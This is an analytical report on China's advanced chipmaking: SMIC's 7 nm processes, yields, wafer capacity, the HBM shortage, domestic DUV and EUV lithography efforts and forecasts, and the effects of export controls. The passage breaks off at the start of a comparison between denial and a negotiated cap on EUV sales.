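SMIC discloses little about its processes, so most of what outsiders know comes from taking apart Chinese phones. A teardown shows how densely SMIC packs its transistors, but it does not show how many chips failed and cannot prove which machines made the chip, as TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process* explains.

SMIC's first 7 nm process, N+1, dates from 2022. An improved version, N+2, appeared in a Huawei phone in late 2023, and N+3 followed in the Kirin 9030 phone processor in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, measured its density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That is slightly more than the 108 million of N6, a refined TSMC 7 nm process that uses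 EUV, but well below the roughly 138 million of TSMC's 5 nm process, so the common label "5 nm-class" is too generous.

| | TSMC | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2022 |
| 5 nm, or equal density | 2020 | about 2028 (forecast) |
| 2 nm | in production in 2026 | no public date |

The 2028 date combines two estimates. STEEL Team and colleagues think SMIC's next process, N+4, could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm. Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI chips to move to N+4 in late 2028, though phone chips might move sooner.

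SMIC's four-year delay at 7 nm cannot come from the lack of EUV, because TSMC made its own first 7 nm chips without it. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC developed the process on the NXT:1980Di, a scanner that Chinese chipmakers could also buy. SMIC used the same kind of scanner and was still late. At 5 nm, TSMC switched to EUV and SMIC could not. If the forecast is right, SMIC's delay will have doubled to eight years, which is the clearest sign of the denial's effect. But the US also introduced controls on other chipmaking tools in those years, and they may account for some of the added delay.

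SMIC gets its density from self-aligned quadruple patterning. For the transistors, a scanner prints guide lines 128 nm apart. The factory coats the sides of each line with a thin film and then removes the line, leaving two lines of film in its place. Repeating the process produces lines 32 nm apart, which further exposures cut to shape. Much of the extra work is therefore done by deposition and etching tools rather than the scanner. According to a comparison cited by Tom's Hardware, a DUV-only 7 nm chip needs about 19 masks for this kind of patterning, up to the second layer of wiring, compared with about 10 with EUV.

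The method has not reached its physical limit. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that runs the STEEL teardown laboratory, argues that the method could also print the finest wiring of TSMC's 5 nm process. But Tom's Hardware notes that yield in the wiring layers can collapse once the total misalignment exceeds the design's tolerance.

Huawei's phones are still not competitive, even though their chips match the density of TSMC's older process. One of Apple's low-power processor cores does 20% more work at 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does at 4.5 watts, according to STEEL Team and colleagues. They attribute the gap partly to Huawei's core designs and partly to SMIC's process.

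### Yields and costs

SMIC does not publish its yields, and outside estimates are less reliable than they look. The American Enterprise Institute says the yield of SMIC's 5 nm process is "as low as 20 percent". That figure comes from a March 2025 press report about a process SMIC had not yet finished, so it does not describe the chips SMIC sells now.

Yield also depends heavily on the size of the die, the piece of silicon that a factory cuts from the wafer. If defects fall at random, then

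yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm². If 70% of these chips worked, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. The formula gives the values in between for Huawei's AI processors, each of which contains two logic dies:

| Die | Area | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% (assumed) |
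| Ascend 950, each die | about 400 mm² | 35% |
| Ascend 910C, each die | about 665 mm² | 18% |
| Die near the maximum size | 800 mm² | 12% |

These figures depend on the assumed 70%, but they show why a process can work well for phones and badly for AI. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that N+3 would not be viable for large data-centre chips. Huawei has partly avoided the problem by shrinking the dies. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950 uses N+3 and was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. Its smaller dies improve the yield but hold less computing power, which makes the processor weaker.

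The American Enterprise Institute also cites an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's. This is very unlikely to be the difference in cost per working chip, which also depends on yield. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, gives a yield of up to 60% for TSMC's newest process. For chips of similar size, a factory with a 20% yield would get a third as many working chips from each wafer as one with a 60% yield, so each chip would cost three times as much if the wafers cost the same. If its wafers cost 40–50% more, each chip would cost more than four times as much.

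The difference is smaller for buyers, perhaps because Nvidia earns high margins. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, and calculates that a dollar buys about 3.4 times as much arithmetic from Nvidia as from Huawei.

### How much SMIC makes

Estimates of China's advanced chip capacity differ by more than a factor of two. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a February Nikkei report that put output at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that SMIC alone would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. The difference between capacity and actual output may explain some of the disagreement.

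Advanced chip production is starting to spread beyond SMIC. According to STEEL Team and colleagues, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, a domestic competitor, at the government's direction. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions output of several thousand wafers a month at Hua Hong by the end of 2026. Nikkei's sources described a national goal of 100,000 wafers within one or two years, and another 500,000 by 2030.

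SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8% of it from China, but the growth that its co-chief executive singled out came from products such as controllers and specialty memory (Ma 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). SMIC does not need EUV to make those products, so its accounts do not settle how the denial affected Chinese chip production.

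Sales of Huawei's Ascend processors are an even poorer guide to what SMIC can do. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, but Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of American export controls. The older 910B processor uses one die and the 910C uses two, so TSMC's dies were roughly enough for everything Huawei shipped in those two years. SMIC made Ascend dies as well, but it is impossible to tell from the sales figures how many of them Huawei needed.

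The stock of TSMC dies was due to run out by about mid-2026, so 2026 is the first year in which SMIC has to supply most of the logic dies. Epoch AI still expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, nearly twice as many as in 2025.

### What 90 machines could print

The American Enterprise Institute argues that China's DUV scanners are more than sufficient for Huawei's plans. By its account, each of the roughly 90 immersion machines bought in 2024 can process at least 275 wafers an hour, and Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies. The institute's own calculation allows for no downtime and gives only a rough result of "several million" wafers. A fuller version runs in two steps:

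wafers per year = machines × wafers per hour × hours × uptime ÷ exposures per wafer

good chips = wafers × chips per wafer × yield

With the institute's 80 lithography steps, and four exposures for each of the 12 finest layers, a 7 nm wafer needs 68 + 48 = 116 exposures. With an assumed uptime of 80%, the machines could process

90 × 275 × 8,760 × 0.8 ÷ 116 ≈ 1.5 million wafers a year

A 300 mm wafer holds about 143 complete dies of 400 mm², the size in the Ascend 950. At the institute's pessimistic yield of 20%, this comes to

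1.5 million × 143 × 0.2 ≈ 43 million good dies a year

That is 27 times Huawei's target. Changing the die and the yield does not bring the two close together:

| Die area | Yield | Good dies a year from 90 machines | Machines needed for 1.6 million dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mm² | 35% | 75 million | 2 |
| 400 mm² | 20% | 43 million | 3 to 4 |
| 665 mm² | 18% | 22 million | 7 |
| 665 mm² | 5% | 6 million | 24 |

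The institute probably counts too many exposures, because dry DUV machines can print many of the 80 steps and self-aligned patterning needs fewer exposures than the institute assumes. But not all 90 machines went to advanced logic, since memory makers and factories for older chips bought immersion scanners too. Calculating the number of machines needed from wafer output avoids that problem. At 116 exposures per wafer, Nikkei's 20,000 wafers a month would occupy about 14 machines, and the 60,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026 would occupy 43. Either number is a modest part of the Chinese fleet.

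So scanners do not currently limit Huawei's AI chip production. Yield matters more, because it determines how many wafers Huawei must buy from SMIC, but Huawei could meet the target even with poor yields. The calculation also assumes that every other tool in the factory can process wafers as fast as the scanners do, and that no other customer wants the wafers.

Phone chips compete with AI chips for China's advanced wafers. If Huawei needed 30 million phone chips a year at a 70% yield, they would take about 8,000 wafers a month. The Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects for 2026 contain about 2.1 million dies, which would take another 3,600 to 6,200 wafers a month at yields of 35% to 20%. Huawei alone would then use most of China's advanced output on Nikkei's estimate, but would leave plenty to spare on the higher one. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang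 and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design, which fits Nikkei's estimate.

The result supports the institute's premise that China can print these dies with machines it already owns, but it gives less support to the policy the institute bases on that premise. If the machines bought in a single year exceed the need by so much, a ban on new sales would do little to reduce Huawei's output in the next year or two. A ban on servicing could eventually reduce it, but SMIC could prioritize its AI lines and strip idle machines for parts.

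New sales matter much more in the longer term. China's goals for 2030 add up to 600,000 advanced wafers a month, which would require about 430 immersion machines on the same assumptions. That is more than three times what ASML sells worldwide in a year. Tighter controls on DUV sales could therefore stop China from reaching its 2030 goals, even though they would barely affect production in 2026.

### The shortage of memory

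An AI processor needs fast memory next to its logic dies, usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM dies. China stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before an American export ban took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung supplied 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline, according to Patel and colleagues.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of this stock in 2026. Its estimate of the year's production, which is uncertain in the details and especially so for smuggling, shows how little of it depends on Chinese HBM:

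| Processor | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei could not make a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading AI models, but Huawei used it in a processor designed for the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed. Huawei's output is growing instead of shrinking. Patel and colleagues also calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM. That is an upper bound, because at a yield of 18% it would take nearly all of the 60,000 wafers a month they attribute to SMIC. Even so, it suggests that the memory shortage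 reduces output this year by far more than a lack of scanners could.

The EUV denial contributes only a little to China's HBM shortage. CXMT, China's main memory maker, has no EUV machines and prints its DRAM by multi-patterning. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) places it three to four years behind the leaders. But Tom's Hardware expects it to process around 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, close to the American producer Micron, so China does not lack ordinary DRAM. CXMT has been slow to convert production to HBM, which requires drilling connections through the dies and stacking them. The tools for those steps are not EUV machines and fall under separate export controls.

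### Does the denial hold?

Many analysts think the denial has held back Chinese chip production. CEIAS puts Chinese logic manufacturing three to five years behind TSMC. The American Enterprise Institute repeats a figure from an article in *Time* that China has 1–2% of the capacity of the American-led chip industry. Epoch AI's estimate is better documented. It converts every processor into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, and puts production in 2026 at 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Even at the edges of the estimate's uncertainty range, Huawei would produce no more than 6% of Nvidia's total.

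Comparing Huawei with Nvidia leaves out other chip designers in China and elsewhere. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's home-made AI computing power. On that basis, China would produce the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, or less than 5% of the world total, and its share would be smaller still if the total included chips from Google and other American designers.

Crediting the EUV denial for China's small share requires showing that the share would stay small once China had enough memory. Epoch AI's forecast gives some support for this. If Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, Nvidia's lead in usable HBM would shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from under 3 times to 9 times, partly because TSMC keeps moving to denser processes and SMIC cannot follow. Huawei would still make only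 about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028, and lithography would explain more of the gap than it does in 2026.

Others argue that DUV has let China partly get around the denial. STEEL Team and colleagues conclude that the denial made advanced chips costlier and more complex for China but did not stop them, and that knowledge of N+3 is now spreading to other factories. To make this case fully, they would have to show SMIC producing large AI dies in volume without TSMC's help, at a cost that lets it expand, and then moving on to N+4. Tom's Hardware observes that the Chinese designer Cambricon's goal of 500,000 AI chips in 2026 would be a good test of SMIC's N+2 process.

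Announcements are not enough to show what Chinese chipmakers can produce. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September Huawei moved its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, but a launch date doesn't establish yield or volume. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites earlier claims of Chinese 5 nm capability that turned out to be false.

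The evidence so far suggests that the denial did not stop China from making 7 nm chips, and could not have done so once SMIC had mastered multi-patterning. But it has kept SMIC from matching TSMC's later processes at a reasonable cost. China's output can therefore grow quickly while its share of the world total stays low, because its competitors are growing too and get more computing power out of each wafer.

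### Separating EUV from everything else

By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia will produce about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. It will ship about four times as many processors, and each will be on average 6.6 times as powerful. Huawei will ship fewer mostly because it is short of memory. The lack of EUV matters more to the difference in power. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips is about twice as dense as N+3, and better yields might let Huawei use dies twice as large. By a rough estimate, that density and die size together would make Huawei's processors up to four times as powerful, provided it had the memory to match. Better energy efficiency would add something, and the rest of the difference comes from design.

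Even this overstates how much the EUV denial did alone, because the denial works only in combination with other controls. Until late 2020 Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers and among the first to use its 5 nm process, so it benefited from EUV without owning a machine. American restrictions on Huawei, not the Dutch licensing decision, ended that access. Huawei got around those restrictions, still without needing its own EUV machine, by obtaining the 2.9 million TSMC dies through a company called Sophgo for roughly $500 million.

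The effects of controls on other equipment are just as hard to separate from those of the EUV denial. Quadruple patterning relies on precise deposition, etching and inspection, and the United States has restricted tools for all three since 2022. It has also restricted chip design software. Each restriction makes it harder to do without EUV, so their effects multiply, and nobody can isolate the effect of one by subtracting the effects of the others.

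Some controls raised Chinese chip production. When the United States restricted Nvidia's sales, Chinese AI firms had to turn to Huawei and Cambricon, which created demand for SMIC's expensive, low-yield chips. Fewer firms would have bought these chips if they had free access to Nvidia's products. State funding also raises production. SMIC's output today therefore doesn't reflect the effect of the EUV denial alone.

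Chinese developers can also use Nvidia chips that were bought under licence, bought before the rules tightened, or smuggled, so domestic production does not measure all the computing power they have. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules. It also finds that after the controls of 2022, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save computing power. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading American models by only months, so a limit on chipmaking machines does not limit AI capability in the same proportion.

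## China's effort to build its own machines

SMIC began testing a Chinese-built immersion DUV machine in 2025, and a state-owned company started making such machines in small numbers in 2026. China's EUV effort is much less advanced. A prototype in Shenzhen has produced EUV light since early 2025, but nobody has reported a working chip from it. The AI Futures Project forecasts large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion DUV machines in the mid-2030s and of Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s. ASML's executives argue that export restrictions bring those dates closer. The restrictions have clearly changed what Chinese companies do, but it is much harder to tell whether they have sped up China's progress.

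### Immersion DUV: trials and first production

For two decades China's main hope in lithography was Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002 to build DUV machines. Its most advanced product is a dry DUV machine for 90 nm chips, which it first built in 2011 and has hardly sold. In December 2023 a shareholder announced that SMEE had a 28 nm machine, then promptly deleted the announcement. Two years later SMEE won a government contract for a scanner with a resolution of only 110 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

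A newer company, Yuliangsheng, has moved faster. Founded in 2022, it is an offshoot of SiCarrier, an equipment maker with close ties to Huawei, though Huawei denies any affiliation. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine, which the newspaper compared to ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from 2008 or 2009. The machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with multi-patterning.

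On 27 July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a state-backed company had begun manufacturing immersion machines, with about five planned for 2026 and about 20 for 2027. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna has two state-owned shareholders and about $1 billion in registered capital, and it has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The buyers are SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. By 30 July Aishengna had delivered the first five machines and factories were starting to validate them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

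Reuters' source called this mass production, but five machines in 2026 would be only about 4% of the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML sells a year. Aishengna's 2027 output would be about 15% of ASML's. The source also said the machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's models. Aishengna has published no figures for the machine's speed or overlay.

The machine Yuliangsheng co-developed also depends on foreign parts. It uses projection lenses from Zeiss, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Many other critical components come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the limit of five machines in 2026 to delays at Japanese suppliers. Governments could restrict those parts too, so a plan for 20 machines in 2027 assumes that they will not or that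 Chinese suppliers will catch up within a year.

Even a small number of machines could matter if they worked well. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *China's Lithography Leap* sets 140 wafers an hour as the minimum for high-volume manufacturing with immersion DUV. Suppose the 25 machines planned by the end of 2027 reached that speed and ran 80% of the time. At 116 exposures per 7 nm wafer, the number used earlier for SMIC, they could process

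25 × 140 × 8,760 × 0.8 ÷ 116 ≈ 211,000 wafers a year

This is about 17,600 a month, close to the lowest estimate of China's current output of advanced chips. But there is no public evidence that the machines can run this fast, or that their overlay is good enough to print one layer in four exposures.

### The EUV prototype and the Shanghai light source

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) first made China's EUV machine public. A team that included former ASML engineers completed the machine in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, partly with salvaged parts. It fills nearly an entire factory floor. The team failed to match the size of ASML's machine, so they made theirs many times larger to get more power.

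The prototype generates EUV light but had made no working chips when Reuters reported on it. Tom's Hardware wrote in August 2026 that the machine had not yet exposed a wafer. Its main weakness is the optics, because the team has struggled to obtain anything like Zeiss's mirrors. A research institute in Changchun fed the light into the machine's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of work. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

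Several Chinese groups are developing EUV light sources. Tom's Hardware reports that a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, compared with about 600 watts in ASML's production machines. Lin Nan, the former ASML researcher, leads a team whose source turns 3.42% of its laser power into EUV light, while a commercial source would need about 5.5%.

The newest light source shown in public is weaker. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a startup founded in 2024 by a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, showed a prototype in Shanghai and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* takes the specifications from the company's product page, which lists more than 15 watts of EUV light from a 1,000-watt laser and over 100 hours of continuous operation. The model on the page may not have been the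 one on display. The company's staff estimated that mass production of the light source, not of a scanner, was three to five years away. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names output power and long-term stability as the main problems.

Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, is unimpressed by China's reported progress. He told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that a Korean company, Esol, makes EUV sources for inspection equipment and has printed a pattern with EUV light. Ahn said one could truthfully announce this as a breakthrough, but it means little for commercial chip production.

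### From light to chips to volume

A light source is one part of a scanner. A working chip needs many patterns printed in exact alignment. A laboratory could print them slowly and throw away most of its chips, but a commercial factory has to print them thousands of times at a cost its customers will pay.

The power of the light source largely determines how fast a scanner works. The light-sensitive resist needs a certain dose of light, so each exposure would take about 40 times as long with a 15-watt source as with a 600-watt one. More power also means more debris from the tin, which can dirty the mirrors. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that China will have made meaningful progress once its source has enough power, is reliable, and does not cause too much contamination.

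In early 2026 a group of Chinese industry leaders, including a co-founder of SMIC, wrote that China had achieved breakthroughs in EUV lasers, optics and the stages that move the wafer. According to an excerpt posted on the industry forum SemiWiki, they described integrating these parts as a problem still to be solved by 2030. The factory also needs suitable materials. According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese firms have barely started research on EUV resists and supply less than 1% of the resists for the main kinds of DUV machine.

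ASML's history shows how long these steps can take. It had a working EUV prototype in 2001, shipped demonstration machines between 2006 and 2008, and produced its first full prototype model in 2010. Its first machine for high-volume production followed in 2017, and Samsung and TSMC used it to make commercial chips in 2019. In the later years ASML worked so closely with TSMC that TSMC's EUV manager described them as "one team".

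### A forecast from ASML's history

The AI Futures Project used this history for a base-rate forecast in June 2026. Such a forecast starts from how long similar efforts took, and only then considers why the new case might differ. The project set two milestones:

- immersion DUV machines capable of 7 nm production enter large-scale commercial use;
- EUV machines capable of 5 nm production enter large-scale commercial use.

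The project estimated each date by two methods. The industry-level method takes the time the world's chip industry needed to get from its first efforts to commercial production and adds it to the year China's efforts began. Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research in 1988, and TSMC began 7 nm production with immersion DUV 30 years later, in 2018. Adding 30 years to 2002, when SMEE was founded, gives 2032. Counting instead from the first DUV machines that ASML and SMEE sold, in 1991 and 2011, gives 2038. For EUV, the project adds the 23 years that commercial development took to either 2015, when China's government made EUV a goal, or 2021, when serious development began there.

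The product-level method matches China's best machine to an older ASML machine. The project judged that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was about as good as ASML's 2007 immersion machines. ASML took eight more years to build the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, and TSMC began 7 nm production three years after that. For EUV, the project compared the Shenzhen prototype to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which came 12 to 14 years before TSMC's 5 nm production.

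| Milestone | Method | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with immersion DUV | Industry | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2011 + 27 = 2038 |
| 7 nm with immersion DUV | Product | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 11 = 2036 |
| 5 nm with EUV | Industry | 2015 + 23 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 |
| 5 nm with EUV | Product | 2025 + 12 = 2037 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

Both methods give a midpoint of about 2035 for DUV. For EUV, the industry method gives 2041 and the product method gives 2038. The project recommends the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV as starting points, and says that a forecast of either milestone in the 2020s needs a strong justification.

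Both methods take their intervals from ASML and its customers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The ranges account only for the choice of start and end dates, so the true date could easily fall outside them.

China can probably develop DUV machines faster than ASML did. The industry moved from one node to the next as customers became ready to pay for it, and nobody was trying to make 7 nm chips in 1991 or 2007. China already knows which machine it wants and owns many examples. SMEE's progress also may not represent the whole country's, since Yuliangsheng overtook it within about three years of being founded.

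The product method may be too optimistic for EUV, because ASML's demonstration machines were good enough to ship to outside users, while the Shenzhen prototype had apparently not exposed a wafer by August 2026. If the Shenzhen machine is closer to ASML's first working prototype of 2001, the interval to 5 nm production becomes 19 years, and the estimated date moves to 2044.

The project discusses reasons to move its dates earlier or later. Chinese engineers can skip approaches that ASML abandoned, such as making EUV light from xenon instead of tin. They can also draw on stolen information, former ASML staff and salvaged parts, and the state will pay for work that no commercial supplier would risk. AI could speed up software and simulation, though the project is very unsure by how much. Tsinghua researchers are also pursuing a different kind of EUV source, based on a particle accelerator, but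 it is at an early stage.

China's suppliers have much less experience than Zeiss and Trumpf had when they began work on EUV. Its chipmakers are also weaker partners than TSMC was. When a wafer fails, their engineers may find it harder to tell whether the scanner or another step was at fault. Export controls on etching, deposition and measuring tools could make it hard to test an EUV machine on 5 nm chips.

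### Did the July news refute the forecast?

The AI Futures Project's forecast is about machines making 7 nm chips commercially on a large scale, while the production news was about five machines, designed for 28 nm, that chipmakers would test. JPMorgan's analysts made much the same distinction the day after the news, noting that volume manufacturing depends on yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafers. Some of the press nevertheless saw a conflict between the two. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) set the news against the forecast's dates and remarked that the forecast was "barely a month old".

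The project already knew about SMIC's trials and a plan to begin mass production in 2027. It expected the 2027 machine to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i, which it dates to 2009. If Aishengna reached that level in 2026, the product method adds six to nine years and gives 2032 to 2035, one year earlier than before. The July news should therefore move the forecast by at most about a year, and even this assumes that the machines perform as well as the NXT:1950i did.

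Wafers made by an Aishengna machine on a production line, with a published yield and speed, would be better evidence. Delivery of close to 20 machines in 2027 would also be strong evidence, because it would show that the supply of parts had improved.

### Faster and slower forecasts

Other forecasts look much further apart than they are, because they use different milestones:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
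|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines | by 2030 |
| The bank UBS | High-volume production of immersion DUV machines | 2028 to 2031 |
| The bank UBS | EUV machines | unlikely before 2036 |
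| AI Futures Project | Large-scale commercial use for 7 nm (DUV) and 5 nm (EUV) | mid-2030s and late 2030s |

China could meet the date in Patel's March 2026 forecast for EUV and still be a decade away from commercial production. The AI Futures Project, whose forecast sounds far less bold, notes that one could have called ASML's EUV machines pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. A working chip in 2028 or 2030 would be an achievement, but it would not show that a factory could use the machine profitably.

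The disagreement over DUV may be more substantial. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) summarises the UBS forecast, which rests partly on a surge in Chinese patents for light sources and lasers. UBS places China's general capabilities at about ASML's level in 2004, the year ASML shipped its first immersion machine. At ASML's pace, China would need until 2037 to build an equivalent of the NXT:1980Di. UBS must therefore expect China to move much faster than ASML did, or be thinking of machines less capable than the NXT:1980Di.

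RAND, an American research organisation, has tried to find out who forecasts this best. Its forecasting site asked the public two questions with precise thresholds:

- Would a Chinese organisation produce immersion DUV machines capable of at least 140 wafers an hour before 2026?
- Would one produce or sell EUV machines capable of at least 90 wafers an hour before 2030?

RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, from May 2026, compared the crowd's answers with those of an expert panel that used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and revise them. Both groups named similar factors, and the experts were slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the report (2026). But only the DUV question had reached its deadline, and at that point China had test machines but none known to meet the threshold. A small advantage on one question is weak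 evidence of which group to trust on EUV in 2030.

### Does denial speed up replacement?

Some good evidence, much of it about Huawei, supports the warning from ASML's executives that restrictions will push China to build rival machines sooner. After American restrictions cut it off from TSMC in September 2020, Huawei began supporting Chinese equipment makers. SiCarrier appeared in 2021 and Yuliangsheng in 2022. Stanciuc reports that Huawei now invests in lithography suppliers and helps get their machines into factories such as SMIC's. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, described this as "a project management role". No Chinese company had previously had both the money and the influence to do it.

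The state has also put more money into chipmaking equipment. The third phase of its main semiconductor fund has about $48 billion, and lithography is one of its targets. CSIS links the fund's focus on equipment to escalating American controls. The fund is several times what ASML spent on EUV research, so a lack of money is unlikely to be holding China back. CSIS doubts that China spends the money well, because state funding tends to produce duplicate projects and local officials have reason to exaggerate their results.

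Chinese chipmakers are also using more domestic equipment. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to use a domestic lithography machine in its factory. In 2025 SMIC was testing one. Chinese companies supplied 35% of the equipment that Chinese factories bought that year, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Since the end of 2025 the government has required factories to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, which should guarantee Aishengna some customers.

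However, most of this followed the American restrictions on Huawei and the wider controls of 2022, and little of it can be traced to the Dutch refusal to license EUV machines. The closest link is that China's secret EUV programme and its drive to recruit chip experts abroad both date from 2019, the year SMIC's licence lapsed. But the United States also put Huawei on its Entity List that year, so the timing alone does not show that the EUV refusal prompted either effort.

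China had also wanted its own EUV machine long before anyone denied it one. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists the targets in Made in China 2025, the industrial plan of 2015, which came out three years before SMIC placed its order:

| Target | Outcome so far |
|---|---|
| Half of 90 nm lithography machines made in China before 2020 | SMEE has sold hardly any |
| Domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 | Trials in 2025, small-scale production in 2026 |
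| Domestic EUV machines before 2030 | Prototype since 2025, with working chips expected in 2028 to 2030 |

Even if the denial sped up China's progress, it has not put China ahead of the schedule it set when it could still hope to buy from ASML. This is weaker evidence against a speedup than it seems, because the targets were ambitions and China might have missed them by more without the restrictions.

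Chinese factories also still prefer ASML's machines where they can get them, because these give better yields and process more wafers. Only 18% of the lithography equipment they bought in 2025 was Chinese, mostly for older chips and packaging, compared with more than 40% of their etching and deposition tools. This gap has two possible explanations, which cannot be separated using these figures. Lithography machines are harder to copy, and American controls restricted other kinds of tool more, while ASML could go on selling many DUV machines. The second explanation would support the claim that denial speeds up replacement.

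The denial has also slowed China's EUV work. If SMIC had received its machine in 2019, Chinese engineers would have had a complete example to study and ASML staff on site to teach them to run it. SMIC would have learned to use EUV masks and resists years ago and would now be a better partner for a Chinese toolmaker, though it would also have had less reason to want one. Reuters' sources, who have inside knowledge of the Shenzhen project, said export restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years.

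The evidence rules out the claim that China is building an EUV machine only because the Netherlands would not license one. It also strongly suggests that the restrictions as a whole brought Huawei into the effort and Chinese machines into SMIC's factories. It cannot show whether China will have a commercial EUV machine earlier or later than if ASML had been allowed to sell its machines there, because nobody can observe what would have happened in that case.

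The executives' warning is more convincing for DUV, where ASML still competes with Chinese machines for the same orders. When ASML can no longer sell an immersion machine to SMIC, Aishengna could try to win the order, and having SMIC test its machines would help it improve them. China had no EUV machine to sell in 2019 and still has none. If Congress passes the MATCH Act and the allies comply, the number of Aishengna machines that SMIC then puts into production will be the best test yet of how much competition from ASML had held them back.

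## What a negotiated cap would have to add

The Netherlands has withheld EUV machines from China for more than seven years without limiting how many ASML sells elsewhere. A negotiated cap would limit the total, including the machines that go to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Dutch licensing could enforce part of that limit, because exports to ASML's largest markets already need a licence. But exports to the United States probably do not need a separate one, and Dutch officials have no obvious ground for refusing a machine just because 30 others have already shipped. The political gap is wider than the licensing one, because a cap would leave fewer machines for the other buyers, who had more available to them when China was denied.

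### The two arrangements compared

| | Denial to China | Negotiated cap |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it limits | Chinese buyers | ASML and all its customers |
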